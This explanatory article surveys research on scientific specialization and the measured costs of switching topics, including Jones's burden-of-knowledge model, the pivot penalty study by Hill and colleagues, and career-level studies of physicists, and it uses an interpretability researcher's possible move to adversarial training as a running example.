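# Researcher specialization and the cost of switching research topics

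## Research specialization and what counts as a change of topic

Research specialization is the concentration of a researcher's work and knowledge in a narrow range of topics or methods. Most scientists specialize, and much of what they build up in one area loses value when they leave it. A topic switch is any move by a researcher to a different topic or method. Economists and sociologists of science have tried to measure the loss from switching, using records of patents, papers and careers. This loss matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, because its research agendas (lasting programmes of work built on one approach to a problem) are young and some may turn out not to work.

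Suppose a researcher has spent three years on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations in the hope of explaining its behaviour and learning what its answers alone would not reveal. Her main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to interpret. Then a colleague compares it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same internal activity to detect one property, and the probe does better on the task she cares about.

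Researchers call this a negative result, meaning a finding that a method does not do what they hoped, or does it no better than something simpler. It seldom settles a question by itself, because the method may still suit another task, or someone may develop a better version within a year. The person best placed to judge also has the most to lose by giving the method up. Meanwhile, another group in her building needs people for adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail so that it fails less often. This work changes how a model behaves without requiring anyone to explain its internals. Her general knowledge of neural networks would be useful there from the first week, but her autoencoder code would hardly help.

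### Four kinds of move

She could keep her tools and ask a new question with them, such as how a model stores facts, or keep her question and take up linear probes. She could leave for another field, such as neuroscience. She could also change employer or role, going from a university to a company or from research to grant-making, with or without changing subject. Real moves often combine these changes. Adversarial training, for example, would give her a new question and a new method within the same broad field. The risks also differ. She may lose access to code and computers when she changes employer, even though her expertise is intact, while a new method may make her expertise less useful without affecting her access.

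People who study science at large can rarely observe a researcher's decision to change topics, so they infer it from changes in the researcher's publications. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the papers of 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists into 26 fields and counts a move when an author publishes in a field for the first time. Under this classification, a switch from interpretability to adversarial training would probably not count as a move, since both belong to computer science.

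Their finer measure compares each paper's reference list with those of the author's papers from the previous three years. They counted the cited works in each field or subfield, for the new paper and for the earlier ones, and took one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts. The result is 0 when the new paper cites the same categories in the same proportions, and 1 when it cites none of them.

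Measures like these detect a change of field best. They detect a new question to the extent that it has its own literature, and they mostly miss a new method if papers on the old and new methods cite the same work. A change of employer does not affect them. They can also wrongly record a change of field, for example when a statistician joins a medical team but does the same work as before.

The closest large-scale parallel to the interpretability case comes from machine learning. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists through the years in which deep neural networks displaced older statistical methods, which was a change of method inside one field. The parallel is imperfect because those scientists saw a rival approach succeed, so they knew what to switch to. A researcher who gets a negative result learns that her own approach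 has disappointed, but may learn nothing about what to do instead.

### Productivity, impact and value

Whether switching topics has a downside depends on which outcome is measured. Productivity is the number of papers or other outputs a researcher produces in a given time. Impact is how much other people use a work, which researchers usually measure by citations. Value to society differs from both, and in alignment it means roughly whether the work makes AI systems safer.

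Publication output and citation impact can move in opposite directions. Bao and colleagues studied persistence, the similarity of a researcher's new papers to their earlier ones. More persistent scientists published more, but they had less impact after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition. A scientist who moved towards the new methods could expect, on average, fewer papers and more citations. These are associations, and people who adapted may have differed in other ways, but they show why a claim about the "cost of switching" needs to specify the outcome.

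*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines people who entered a doctoral programme outside the subject of their previous degree. At any given time, these students were on average 10.7% less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in the same subject. The study found no significant difference between the two groups in how many papers they published or how often others cited those papers.

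None of these studies measured value to society, and citations are a poor measure of it. A careful paper showing that a popular method fails may get few citations and still save dozens of people a year of work. Papers on a crowded topic get cited partly because many researchers work on it. A researcher who leaves it for a neglected problem could do more good despite losing readers, though the problem may have been neglected for good reasons.

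### Why researchers specialize

The best-known explanation is what the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009), Jones began from the observation that each generation must learn what earlier ones found before it can add anything. As knowledge grows, newcomers can either study for longer, which leaves fewer working years, or cover less ground, which makes them dependent on people who cover the rest.

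In his model, the knowledge behind an area of application, such as aircraft or drugs, lies around a circle. A future innovator chooses an area, a point on its circle and an arc of breadth *b* starting from that point. If *D* is the depth of knowledge in the area, her education costs

*E* = (*b* × *D*)^ε, with ε greater than 0,

so that greater depth makes every unit of breadth more expensive. Broader people have more ideas. But carrying out any idea requires knowledge from the whole circle, so an innovator whose arc covers a fraction *b* of it needs a team of 1/*b* people, rounded up. Someone who covers half the circle needs one partner, and someone who covers three tenths of it works in a team of four.

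In the model, innovators of the same generation spend the same amount on education whichever area they choose. If one area offered a better lifetime income after the cost of education, newcomers would crowd into it and duplicate each other's work until the advantage disappeared. Because incomes are equal across areas, only breadth *b* adjusts to depth *D*, so *b* is half as large where *D* is twice as large. Over time, people get more education because incomes rise, but they still become narrower if knowledge deepens fast enough. If productivity grows at rate *g* and depth at rate δ*g*, breadth changes from one generation to the next at the rate (1/ε − δ)*g*, which is negative whenever δ exceeds 1/ε.

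Jones used 2.1 million United States patents from 1975 to 1999 with named inventors, and found birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors. Over the period, the average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors per patent. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade among people who first appeared in the records after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35.

Specialization was harder to observe, so Jones used a proxy, the probability that an inventor's next patent was in a different technological class. He included only inventors who patented alone, because a narrow specialist on a large team may have patents in many classes. Between 1975 and 1993, this probability fell by about 6% per decade in relative terms. It fell in 34 of 36 technological categories, but the decline was statistically significant in only 20 of them.

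Comparisons between technologies also fit the model. In 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and organic compounds, inventors made their first invention at an average age of about 29, while average team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Solo inventors whose patents built, directly or indirectly, on more earlier patents were also less likely to change class. However, Jones built the model to account for these facts, so they support it less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

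His figures also show that the measured frequency of switching depends on how finely patents are classified. With 414 patent classes, about 54% of consecutive solo patents crossed a boundary. With 36 categories the share was 42%, and with six it was 29%. Switching declined by close to 6% a decade under all three classifications, which is a reason to trust trends in switching more than levels.

Inventors may have switched less often because they had better reasons to stay, and not because switching became harder. One detail favours Jones's reading that it did become harder. Inventors who changed class tended to have gone longer since their last patent, and he suggested that they needed the time to re-educate themselves. The model does not allow switching, because each person chooses an area once, for life. By extension, someone who did change would have to learn a second area at the current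 depth of knowledge, having already spent years on the first.

### Depth and breadth since 2010

Jones's data end in 1999, long before researchers could use language models to explain unfamiliar literature or fix unfamiliar code. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) asked whether broad individual knowledge has begun to replace deep specialization. They sampled 500 articles a year from each of six fields for 2010 to 2025 and reconstructed the earlier publications of 1,754 authors. They set the distance between two topics at 0 if the topics are identical, 1/3 if they share a subfield, 2/3 if they share only a field, and 1 otherwise. They measured breadth as the average distance between two topics drawn at random from the mix of topics in a paper or a person's work.

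Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by an estimated 37.3%. Papers became slightly narrower, by 0.0144 on the scale from 0 to 1, though their breadth stayed roughly flat in computer science. The literature they cited stayed as varied as before or became a little more so. The breadth of established authors' recent work changed little and was 0.019 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014 (95% confidence interval −0.008 to 0.046).

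The burden of knowledge would lead one to expect larger teams, but not individuals who fail to narrow their range of topics. Part of the explanation may be the problem that led Jones to exclude teams. Nee and colleagues counted co-authored papers in each person's history, so as teams grow, a researcher can accumulate a wider list of topics without gaining wider skills. They adjusted for how much each author had recently published, but their data did not show who did what on each paper.

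They also compared authors' past work with the citations their next paper received. They measured depth as the amount of an author's recent work in the same subfield as that paper, and scored citations as one plus the paper's citations relative to the norm for its subfield and year. An increase of one standard deviation in depth was associated with an 8.2% higher score (interval 1.9% to 14.9%). The estimate for breadth was 1.8%, with an interval that included zero. The association with depth weakened when they looked only at whether a paper reached the most cited tenth, so depth is more closely associated with ordinary recognition than with outstanding success.

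Zheng and colleagues reported a sharper move towards breadth after 2022. In their sample, 35.5% of authors published in a field new to them in 2025, against 30.4% in 2022, and the 2025 figure was 23.2% above the earlier trend. Established scientists moved further from their previous reference lists, while junior scientists barely changed. The sample includes only authors with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025, so it favours people who were busy in those years, but the rise remained after they controlled for the number of publications. Nee and colleagues also found that individuals broadened somewhat in the same years, but their estimate was smaller when they considered only each author's last ten works.

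Researchers who publish in more fields do not necessarily use more skills. In a separate set of 137,120 papers, Zheng and colleagues found that the average number of roles each author reported, such as writing software or analysing data, fell from 4.78 in 2022 to 4.56 in 2025. People may be doing fewer kinds of tasks across more fields. Neither group of researchers could establish that language models caused the changes.

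### What a specialist owns

An interpretability researcher's capital includes facts and theory, tools and code, unwritten skill and judgement, collaborators, and a reputation. None of these studies measured the value of each part separately, so how well each one transfers to a new topic is largely a matter of judgement.

The more general a fact or theory is, the more useful it remains after a change of topic. Linear algebra, statistics and an understanding of how neural networks learn would all help a researcher who moved from autoencoders to adversarial training, but remembering in detail which autoencoder variants behave badly would not. Jones stressed that human capital differs from machinery because its owner cannot easily transfer it to someone else. A laboratory that changes direction can sell a microscope and spend the money on something else, but a researcher cannot sell her knowledge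 of autoencoders and can replace it only as fast as she can learn.

Tools carry over only partly when a researcher changes topic. The habits of running large experiments and the code that supports them are useful across most of machine learning, but a library written for one method loses most of its use when she abandons that method. If her employer owns the code and the computers, she may keep access to them when she changes methods but lose it when she changes jobs.

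Unwritten skill includes knowing which surprising result is probably a bug and when an experiment has gone on long enough. Some of this is general scientific judgement, but the rest comes from watching one kind of experiment fail in many ways, and a researcher who changes topic would have to learn that part again. Zheng and colleagues noted that people who enter an unfamiliar area must learn its vocabulary and how to assess its standards of evidence. The advantage of depth that Nee and colleagues measured may partly reflect such judgement, although they cautioned that it could also reflect better resources, the choice of topic or recognition that builds on earlier recognition.

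Skills can transfer well to a new area that lacks them. Bao and colleagues observed that scientists who adapt successfully often do so by applying a method they already know to a new domain. This favours researchers who keep their method and change their question over those whose method has failed.

When a researcher changes topics, her collaborators can stop being useful to her work even if they remain friends. In Jones's model, a narrow specialist is productive only because other people cover the rest of the knowledge, so the narrower her specialty, the more she depends on her team. If the whole team moves with her, she keeps its habits of working together, but the team may still lack the knowledge that the new problem requires. If she moves alone, she has to find people with complementary knowledge in a field where few know what she can do.

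Reputation is probably the part of a specialization that transfers least to a new field. Bao and colleagues listed lost status in the old community and uncertain recognition in the new one among the disadvantages of changing field. Hill and colleagues studied the pivot penalty, the fall in a work's impact as it departs further from its author's earlier work. Summarizing that research, Xiang and colleagues also wrote that reputation, professional networks and expertise stay behind in the old community.

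Their own evidence complicates that account, because doctoral applicants have little reputation to leave behind. Among 171,347 applications to one large public university between 2013 and 2023, 38.5% were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree. After controlling for grades and other characteristics, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, against a baseline of 15.0%. Some of the disadvantage must therefore come from lacking what people in the new field look for, not only from giving up what was valued in the old one. A recommendation from someone who had published in the target field appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. That estimate was not statistically significant on the researchers' main measure of distance between subjects, but it was on both of their alternative measures.

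## The measured loss of impact when researchers move away from their past work

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the largest study measuring what researchers lose by moving away from their past work. It found that in almost every field, a paper has less impact the further it lies from its authors' earlier work. Benjamin Jones, one of the coauthors, also developed a model of the burden of knowledge, which implies that moving should get harder as knowledge deepens. The study provides much stronger evidence that this pivot penalty exists than of what causes it, and only indirect evidence on whether a particular researcher should move.

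### How pivot size works

Pivot size is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how far a new paper departs from its author's earlier work. Hill and colleagues built it from the journals that papers cite. For each author, they counted how often the papers of the previous three years cited each journal, and did the same for the new paper. Writing the earlier counts as a list **p** and the new ones as a list **n**,

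pivot size = 1 − (**p** · **n**) / (|**p**| × |**n**|).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, so the measure works like Zheng and colleagues' measure but compares journals instead of fields and subfields. It depends only on each journal's share of a list, so a long reference list does not by itself produce a large pivot.

Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited journal A six times, B three times and C once, and her new paper cites them five times, four times and once. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the products gives 6 × 5 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 43. Treated as vectors, the earlier counts have a length of √(36 + 9 + 1), or about 6.78, and the new counts have a length of √(25 + 16 + 1), or about 6.48. Dividing 43 by the product of these lengths gives a similarity of about 0.98, and subtracting that from 1 gives a pivot size of about 0.02.

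Suppose instead that the new paper cites A once, B not at all, C once, and a journal she has never cited before, D, eight times. Only A and C add to the sum, which is 6 + 1 = 7. The new list has a length of √66, or about 8.12, so the similarity is 7 / (6.78 × 8.12), or about 0.13, and the pivot size is about 0.87.

Three authors who wrote about the new coronavirus in 2020 illustrate these scores. One had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18. Another had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza and scored 0.51. The third, who had published on crime statistics and on how things spread through networks, scored 0.95 for work on forecasting the epidemic. That author may have reused much of the mathematics, since models of crimes that set off further crimes resemble models of infection. A score near 1 therefore shows that an author has moved to a new literature,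 but not necessarily that the work required new skills.

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), written for The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, reports that an independent evaluator of the working paper questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues did repeat the analysis with 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals. Pivots looked smaller with these broader categories, with only 5% of papers above 0.5, but the penalty remained. It also remained when they compared each paper with everything its author had ever published, and when they excluded papers with short reference lists.

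A database that merges two people with the same name would also produce false pivots. To check for this, the researchers randomly selected ten authors who had a paper with a pivot size above 0.95. They compared these papers, and 148 earlier ones attributed to the same people, with public CVs and profiles. All ten large pivots were genuine.

### The size of the penalty

The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. It includes only researchers with at least five publications, and it averages the authors' pivot sizes when a paper has several authors. The main outcome is the hit rate, the share of papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year. If papers were not compared within their field, a move from mathematics to medicine would seem to raise impact merely because medical papers collect more citations.

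The hit rate fell from 7.4% for the smallest pivots to 2.2% for the largest. Hill and colleagues found similar declines with several other outcomes:

| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers among the 5% most cited | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | about 30% above | about 55% below |
| Average citation percentile | 58th | 36th |
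| Hit rate compared with the same researcher's average | +2.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Patents among the 5% most cited | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Preprints that reach publication within five years | nearly all | about two thirds |

The figures for average citations and percentiles show that a typical large-pivot paper is cited less than a typical small-pivot paper, so the loss is not confined to a few top papers. Pivot size is still a poor predictor of whether any single paper becomes a hit, since most papers miss the top 5% whether or not their authors have changed topics. In regressions on papers from 2010, it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in which papers became hits.

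The preprint figures suggest that the main result understates the penalty. Among 1.07 million preprints released from 2015 to 2018, those with the largest pivots were published 35% less often than those with the smallest. Unpublished papers cannot become hits, so counting them would lower the 2.2% figure to roughly 1.4%. (The supplement to the *Nature* paper describes this reduction as two thirds, but a publication rate of two thirds implies a reduction of one third.) Some researchers may have lost interest in their unpublished preprints, which is more likely when the topic is a sideline.

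Pivot size averages about 0.7 when a researcher publishes in one of 22 broad fields for the first time, and about 0.5 otherwise. In recent years, a difference of that size has been associated with a drop of about two percentage points in the chance of a high-impact paper, a relative drop of about 40%.

Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 93.5% of the 153 scientific fields with enough papers to test, and in 91.3% of 127 patent classes. The ten fields without this pattern contain only 0.18% of papers, but the three largest are all in computing: distributed computing, computer hardware and a residual category of information and computing sciences. Hill and colleagues pointed out that computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and that databases often record each year's proceedings as a new journal. An author who cites the same conference every year can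 therefore appear to pivot constantly. The larger computing fields do show the usual penalty, but the measure is probably least reliable in conference-based subjects, including machine learning, where most alignment researchers work.

The penalty has also grown. The relationship became more negative in 88.2% of fields between 1970 and 2019, and in 76.4% of patent classes between 1980 and 2015. The burden of knowledge would lead one to expect this, but according to Kao and Reinstein, the evaluator for The Unjournal also raised the possibility that journals' preferences had changed. If editors and referees have become less receptive to outsiders, the penalty could have grown even if outsiders don't have more to learn than before. The growth in the patent penalty counts somewhat against this explanation, because journal editors do not decide which patents other inventors cite.

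### Reputation

When researchers change fields, their papers may attract fewer readers because the authors are unfamiliar there, even if the work is as good as other papers in the field. C. Brandon Ogbunu, an evolutionary biologist at Yale, considered this a large part of the explanation for the pivot penalty in Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025). A colleague had complimented him on a study he worked on about the pandemic's effect on the United States prison population, but wondered what it had to do with his expertise. Ogbunu argued that the penalty supports the cynical view that networks and pedigree bring recognition regardless of quality. He also granted that some suspicion of outsiders is justified, since a cell biologist who takes up linguistics has to learn the field's history and methods.

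The cause of the loss matters to researchers considering a move. If their new work has less impact because they are not yet known in the field, it may be as useful as their earlier work, and a well-known co-author or a patient employer could offset the loss. Better publicity will not help if the work is worse because they lack expertise.

To reduce the influence of reputation, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal, whose readers presumably know her name equally well whichever paper they read. They fitted straight lines to 3.7 million author–paper records from 2005 to 2010. Among all of a researcher's papers, an increase in pivot size from 0 to 1 was associated with a hit rate 4.1 percentage points lower. Among her papers in the same journal, the difference was 3.1 points, or about 26% smaller.

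Reputation may account for more or less than 26% of the penalty. Editors choose papers partly for their quality, so two papers in the same journal are more alike in quality than two chosen at random, and some of the flattening may come from removing differences in quality. But a broad journal has many separate readerships, and a chemist well known to its chemists may be a stranger to its biologists. In that case, the comparison would leave some of the effect of reputation in place. The result does show that most of the penalty remains when researchers publish somewhere familiar.

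In the same set of regressions, the researchers also compared only papers that an author had published in journals of the same field. The slope was 4.3 points, no flatter than among all of her papers. A new topic can evidently bring a penalty even when the researcher stays in her field, although journal data can hardly capture a change such as the one from autoencoders to adversarial training.

Among papers from 2010, Hill and colleagues selected authors who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, and compared each author's papers with one another. The slope was 5.0 points for people in the first three years after their first publication, 3.7 for those four to nine years in, and 3.1 for those with ten years or more. Each figure is uncertain enough that the differences between the groups may be chance. But the results do not fit lost reputation as the main cause. Beginners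 have little reputation to lose, so one would then expect a slope near zero for them and a steep one for veterans.

These beginners were not typical, because someone who publishes five papers in the first three years of a career has probably joined an established laboratory and may share its reputation. A separate comparison, between different researchers instead of between papers by the same researcher, also showed a somewhat steeper penalty for older researchers. Each year of career added about 0.1 points to a slope that began at 6.4. The researchers called this effect small, which is fair for one year, but twenty years would make the slope about a third steeper. Reputation, or something else that accumulates with age, may therefore add to a penalty that exists without it.

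That conclusion fits the disadvantage that Xiang and colleagues found among applicants to doctoral programmes in a new field, which they attributed partly to missing training and a perceived lack of fit. However, perceived fit is closer to reputation than to expertise, because an admissions committee can misjudge a capable outsider as easily as a journal's readers can.

Hill and colleagues studied 802,000 patents owned by publicly traded companies, using estimates of each patent's value based on how the company's share price moved on the day the patent was issued. Patents with larger pivots were worth substantially less. Reputation alone is unlikely to explain this result, because few investors can know whether an inventor is well known in the relevant technology, and they are unlikely to care about scientific standing. However, share prices are a noisy measure of a single patent's worth,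 and investors may undervalue inventions outside a company's usual business.

### Expertise

If reputation explains only part of the penalty, missing expertise may well explain much of the rest. Expertise is hard to observe directly across millions of papers, so Hill and colleagues looked for signs of it in which journals a paper cites together. Some pairs of journals appear in the same reference lists far more often than expected by chance, while others hardly ever do. They classed a paper as novel if the most unusual tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance, and as conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in half of all papers.

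Earlier research had found that high-impact papers tend to draw mostly on conventional combinations and add a few new ones. Papers with large pivots had more unusual combinations, so the work was new to science as well as to the researchers, but they had far fewer conventional ones. A natural interpretation is that newcomers do not yet know which ideas in a field belong together.

This suggests that researchers who move should anchor their work in the conventions of either the old field or the new one, as Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, advised in Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025). But another analysis in the same study weakens the case for that advice. If a lack of conventional grounding caused the penalty, the penalty should shrink or disappear among papers with equally conventional reference lists. Hill and colleagues tested this with papers from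 2010. Among the middle half of papers by conventionality, the slope was 10.1 points, and it was 9.8 points after they also controlled for the exact degree of conventionality and novelty. Among the middle 2% of papers, the slopes were 10.6 and 10.1 points.

The penalty hardly changes when conventionality is held fixed, and conventionality no longer predicts hits once pivot size is taken into account. Large pivots and unconventional reference lists go together, but the reference lists do not appear to be how pivots reduce impact. A lack of expertise could still cause the penalty, because a newcomer can copy a conventional reference list from a review article without understanding the papers on it, and an expert who reads the work can tell. The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect: reputation, the alternative, accounts for only part of the penalty. More direct evidence would come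 from specialists who judged the quality of papers without knowing who wrote them.

### Whether large moves are good gambles

Theories of creativity often treat exploration as a gamble. It fails more often than familiar work, which produces steady, modest results, but it occasionally leads to something extraordinary. On this view, a lower average would be acceptable in exchange for a better chance of a breakthrough. Even the fall in the hit rate would not refute this view if large pivots were rare among the top 5% of papers but common among the top 0.1%.

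Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots and the tenth with the largest, from a set of 34.4 million. Papers with large pivots had worse results on average and fewer extreme successes. Large pivots were almost twice as common as small ones in the least cited tenth of all papers, while small pivots were almost three times as common as large ones in the most cited tenth. The imbalance grew nearer the top, with small-pivot papers between three and seven times as likely to reach thresholds from the top 10% to the top 0.1%.

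Undark cites famous exceptions, including the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, whose book *What Is Life?* (1944) became a landmark in biology, and whole subjects, such as systems biology, that began with people bringing methods from one field to another. Ogbunu acknowledged that such cases do not describe the average person who changes fields. People are also more likely to remember a success like Schrödinger's than a physicist's failed book on biology.

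Xiang and colleagues also found that students who changed subject for their doctorate were no more likely than others to achieve exceptional numbers of publications or citations.

Kao and Reinstein also relayed the concern that the rewards of bold work may arrive late, since a paper that opens a new area may not be widely read for years. Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five and ten years after publication and found a similar penalty each time, so a modest delay cannot explain it. Their check does not cover rewards that come through other papers. If a researcher's first paper in a new area attracts little notice but enables an important fifth one, the first still counts as a failure and the fifth is likely to count as a small pivot.

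### Teams, new co-authors and grants

A researcher who lacks knowledge of a new area could work with someone who has it, and people who pivot do seem to try this. Among 951,000 papers from 2020 with exactly five authors, Hill and colleagues found larger pivots where more of the co-authors were new to each other. At each pivot size, larger teams and teams with new co-authors tended to have more impact. But larger pivots still went with less impact in both large and small teams, and in teams with and without new co-authors.

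This is weaker evidence against collaboration than it may seem, because the researchers counted all new co-authors, who may be students, other newcomers or leading specialists in the target area. Only a specialist supplies the expertise that the person moving lacks. Nobody has shown with these data that pairing a newcomer with an established specialist fails. Speaking to Physics World, Wang recommended such pairings, along with protected time to explore.

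Differences in funding do not seem to explain the whole penalty. Grants usually support a stated programme of work, and the share of papers that acknowledged one fell steadily as pivot size rose, but Hill and colleagues found the penalty in papers both with and without grants. It also remained when they controlled simultaneously for team size, new co-authors, funding, career stage and the impact of the researchers' earlier work. These checks used papers from 2020, which had not had time to collect citations, so the outcome was the usual hit rate of the journal in which each paper appeared. They therefore show that large pivots end up in less prominent journals even with comparable teams and funding, but not that readers cite them less.

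### From a weaker paper to a costly move

The penalty would be misleading if the people who pivot were simply weaker researchers. Hill and colleagues therefore used fixed effects, which compare each person's papers only with that person's other papers. This removes every difference between people that stays constant, such as talent or the prestige of their training, even if nobody has measured it. The gap shrank from 5.2 points across all papers to 3.9, running from 2.1 points above the researcher's own average to 1.8 points below it. In the sample for the same-journal test, the slope fell further, from 7.5 points to 4.1. Between a quarter and nearly half of the raw penalty therefore reflects differences between the people who pivot and those who don't, so the smaller figure is the better starting point for a researcher estimating her own prospects.

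Fixed effects cannot account for anything that changes during a career. Suppose a researcher writes four successful papers on a good idea, has nothing more to add and moves to a new topic. Her large pivot would appear to carry a penalty compared with her earlier small ones, even if a fifth paper on the old topic would have been just as weak. A researcher might also move because of illness, a lost grant or a new job, each of which could reduce the quality of her work for a while.

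The penalty also appears among patents, which is weak evidence that it doesn't arise only because people change topics when they run out of ideas. Hill and colleagues noted that companies often assign inventors to new areas or tell them to continue in old ones, so an inventor who moves has not necessarily run out of ideas. But managers may send people into unfamiliar areas when the company is already behind, which could also contribute to the penalty.

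A second difficulty is that many large pivots are side projects rather than moves to a new field. The study counts a co-authored paper towards every author's record, whatever each of them contributed. A statistician who spends a week analysing data for ecologists and then returns to statistics is therefore recorded as having made a large pivot. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that scientists once tended to stay with a topic for a long time before changing, but now tend to work on several at once. Side projects probably get less of a researcher's attention than her main work, and may have less impact for that reason. The penalty for researchers who commit fully to a new area could be smaller than the average, but the published figures do not separate them from researchers with side projects.

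The penalty is also measured only on finished papers, so if a researcher spends two years learning a new subject and then writes one excellent paper, the data include the paper but not the two years. Taken at face value, the raw hit rates imply that ten papers with the smallest pivots would yield 0.74 hits on average, and ten with the largest would yield 0.22. If the move also halved her output to five papers, she could expect 0.11 hits. If it gave her more ideas and doubled her output to twenty, she could expect 0.44. The penalty alone doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. Among the machine-learning researchers whom Bao and colleagues followed, output and impact moved in opposite directions, and *Become a better you* (2021) found no association between changes of direction and changes in productivity among more than 14,000 physicists.

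The formula for pivot size also limits what can be learned from the study about people who stay in a new area. Once the researcher in the worked example has published her paper with a pivot size of 0.87, its references join her record, which now has seven citations to A, three to B, two to C and eight to D. If her next paper has the same reference list, its pivot size is only 0.20. It would be 0.76 if she had made ten times as many citations before the first of these papers, but her old papers drop out of the comparison after three years. Either way, someone who settles in a new field is soon recorded as making small pivots, and any later success there counts towards the measured advantage of staying close to past work.

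Hill and colleagues thus mainly measured the impact of the first papers after a researcher moves away from her past work. They did not establish how long the disadvantage lasts if she stays in the new area, or whether her later work makes up for it. Wang told Physics World that changing direction appears difficult and costly "at least initially".

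## What studies of whole careers find about switching and staying

The reception of a researcher's first paper on a new topic is a poor guide to how her next ten years will go. Several groups have compared whole careers, or long stretches of them, and their results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the groups measured different things. Physicists who switch topics frequently tend to have fewer citations per paper, but those who end up far from their original topic tend to gain citations.

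### Frequent switches and lasting moves

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, by An Zeng and colleagues, drew on 482,566 papers in American Physical Society journals. The team built a network of each physicist's papers, linking any two that shared at least one reference. Papers on the same problem tend to cite the same earlier work, so they form clusters. The team counted each cluster of three or more papers as a topic.

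An algorithm looked for the grouping with the highest modularity, a score that rises when papers in the same cluster have more links than chance would give them:

*Q* = (1/2*m*) × Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*).

The sum covers pairs of papers in the same cluster. *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if papers *i* and *j* are linked and 0 if they aren't, *k*ᵢ is the number of links paper *i* has, and *m* is the number of links in the network. If a network has 30 links, and one paper has four of them and another has three, the expected number of links between the two papers is 4 × 3 / 60, or 0.2. Putting them in the same cluster raises the score if they are linked, because 1 − 0.2 is positive, and lowers it if they aren't.

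Clusters are reliable only for physicists with many papers, so the main analysis covers the 3,420 who had at least 50 in these journals. They typically had about four topics, and half of them had over 70% of their papers in their three largest topics. As a check, the team confirmed that papers in the same cluster tended to have the same official physics classification codes.

An Zeng and colleagues measured switching as the probability that two consecutive papers by a scientist were on different topics. The 10% of physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage of their careers. The researchers suggested that frequent switching weakens the impression that a scientist leads a particular field. The main results were similar for 15,373 physicists with at least 20 papers and for a separate set of computer scientists.

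The study's main weakness is its sample, since the 3,420 physicists are only 1.4% of the authors in the data and few of them can have had unsuccessful careers. The measure also counts a return to an old topic as a switch, so a physicist who alternates papers between two long-running projects gets the highest possible score without dropping either one.

In *Become a better you*, Xiaoyao Yu, Boleslaw Szymanski and Tao Jia measured lasting moves instead. They compared the first eight and last eight papers of each of 14,726 physicists who had published at least 16 papers in the same journals. They calculated what share of each set fell in each of 67 subfields of physics, then used these shares to calculate direction change in the same way as pivot size. A score of 1 means that the two sets had no subfield in common. To measure impact, they divided a paper's citations in its first two years by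 the average for papers of the same year.

Physicists who had moved further were more likely to have raised their impact, and their average relative gain was larger. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared two adjacent sets of eight papers from anywhere in a career. It remained after they adjusted for each paper's field, so moves into highly cited fields do not explain it. A broader mix of topics does not explain it either, because the diversity of work by physicists who raised their impact hardly changed on average. The researchers thought these physicists had probably brought existing expertise to a new field and solved its problems in a new way.

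The researchers reported very high correlations between direction change and the chance of improvement, 0.78 for the two ends of a career and 0.92 for adjacent sets. But these correlations are between groups of physicists. The researchers sorted physicists into narrow bands of direction change and calculated the share of each band that had improved, which averages away most of the differences between individuals. The relationship among individual physicists could therefore be weak even though the correlation between bands is 0.92.

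To reconcile their result with An Zeng's, they imagined two physicists with 16 papers each. The first writes eight papers on topic A and then eight on topic B. Her direction change is 1, but she has switched only once in 15 opportunities. The second alternates between A and B, so she switches all 15 times, but her direction change is 0 because both halves of her career contain the same mix. Among the real physicists, the two measures were unrelated. Frequent switching could therefore go with fewer citations even if a lasting move goes with more.

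### Specialists, generalists and experience

Studies in other fields also suggest that researchers can do well by focusing narrowly at any one time and changing their focus over their careers. In its review of earlier studies, *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) describes work by de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2022), who divided biomedical researchers' careers into three-year windows. Researchers who concentrated on a few topics within a window had more impact, but impact also rose when the topics changed from one window to the next. Chakraborty and colleagues (2015) found that the computer scientists with the most impact covered diverse topics over their careers but worked in only one or two fields at any given time.

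Some studies in the review favour staying with a topic. Jamali and colleagues (2020) found that Australian professors of physics, chemistry and biology whose publications were more diverse had less impact and published fewer papers. But a measure of diversity over a whole career doesn't distinguish someone who switched topics once, halfway through, from someone who split every year between two topics. If only the second pattern is harmful, researchers who score as diverse would still do worse on average.

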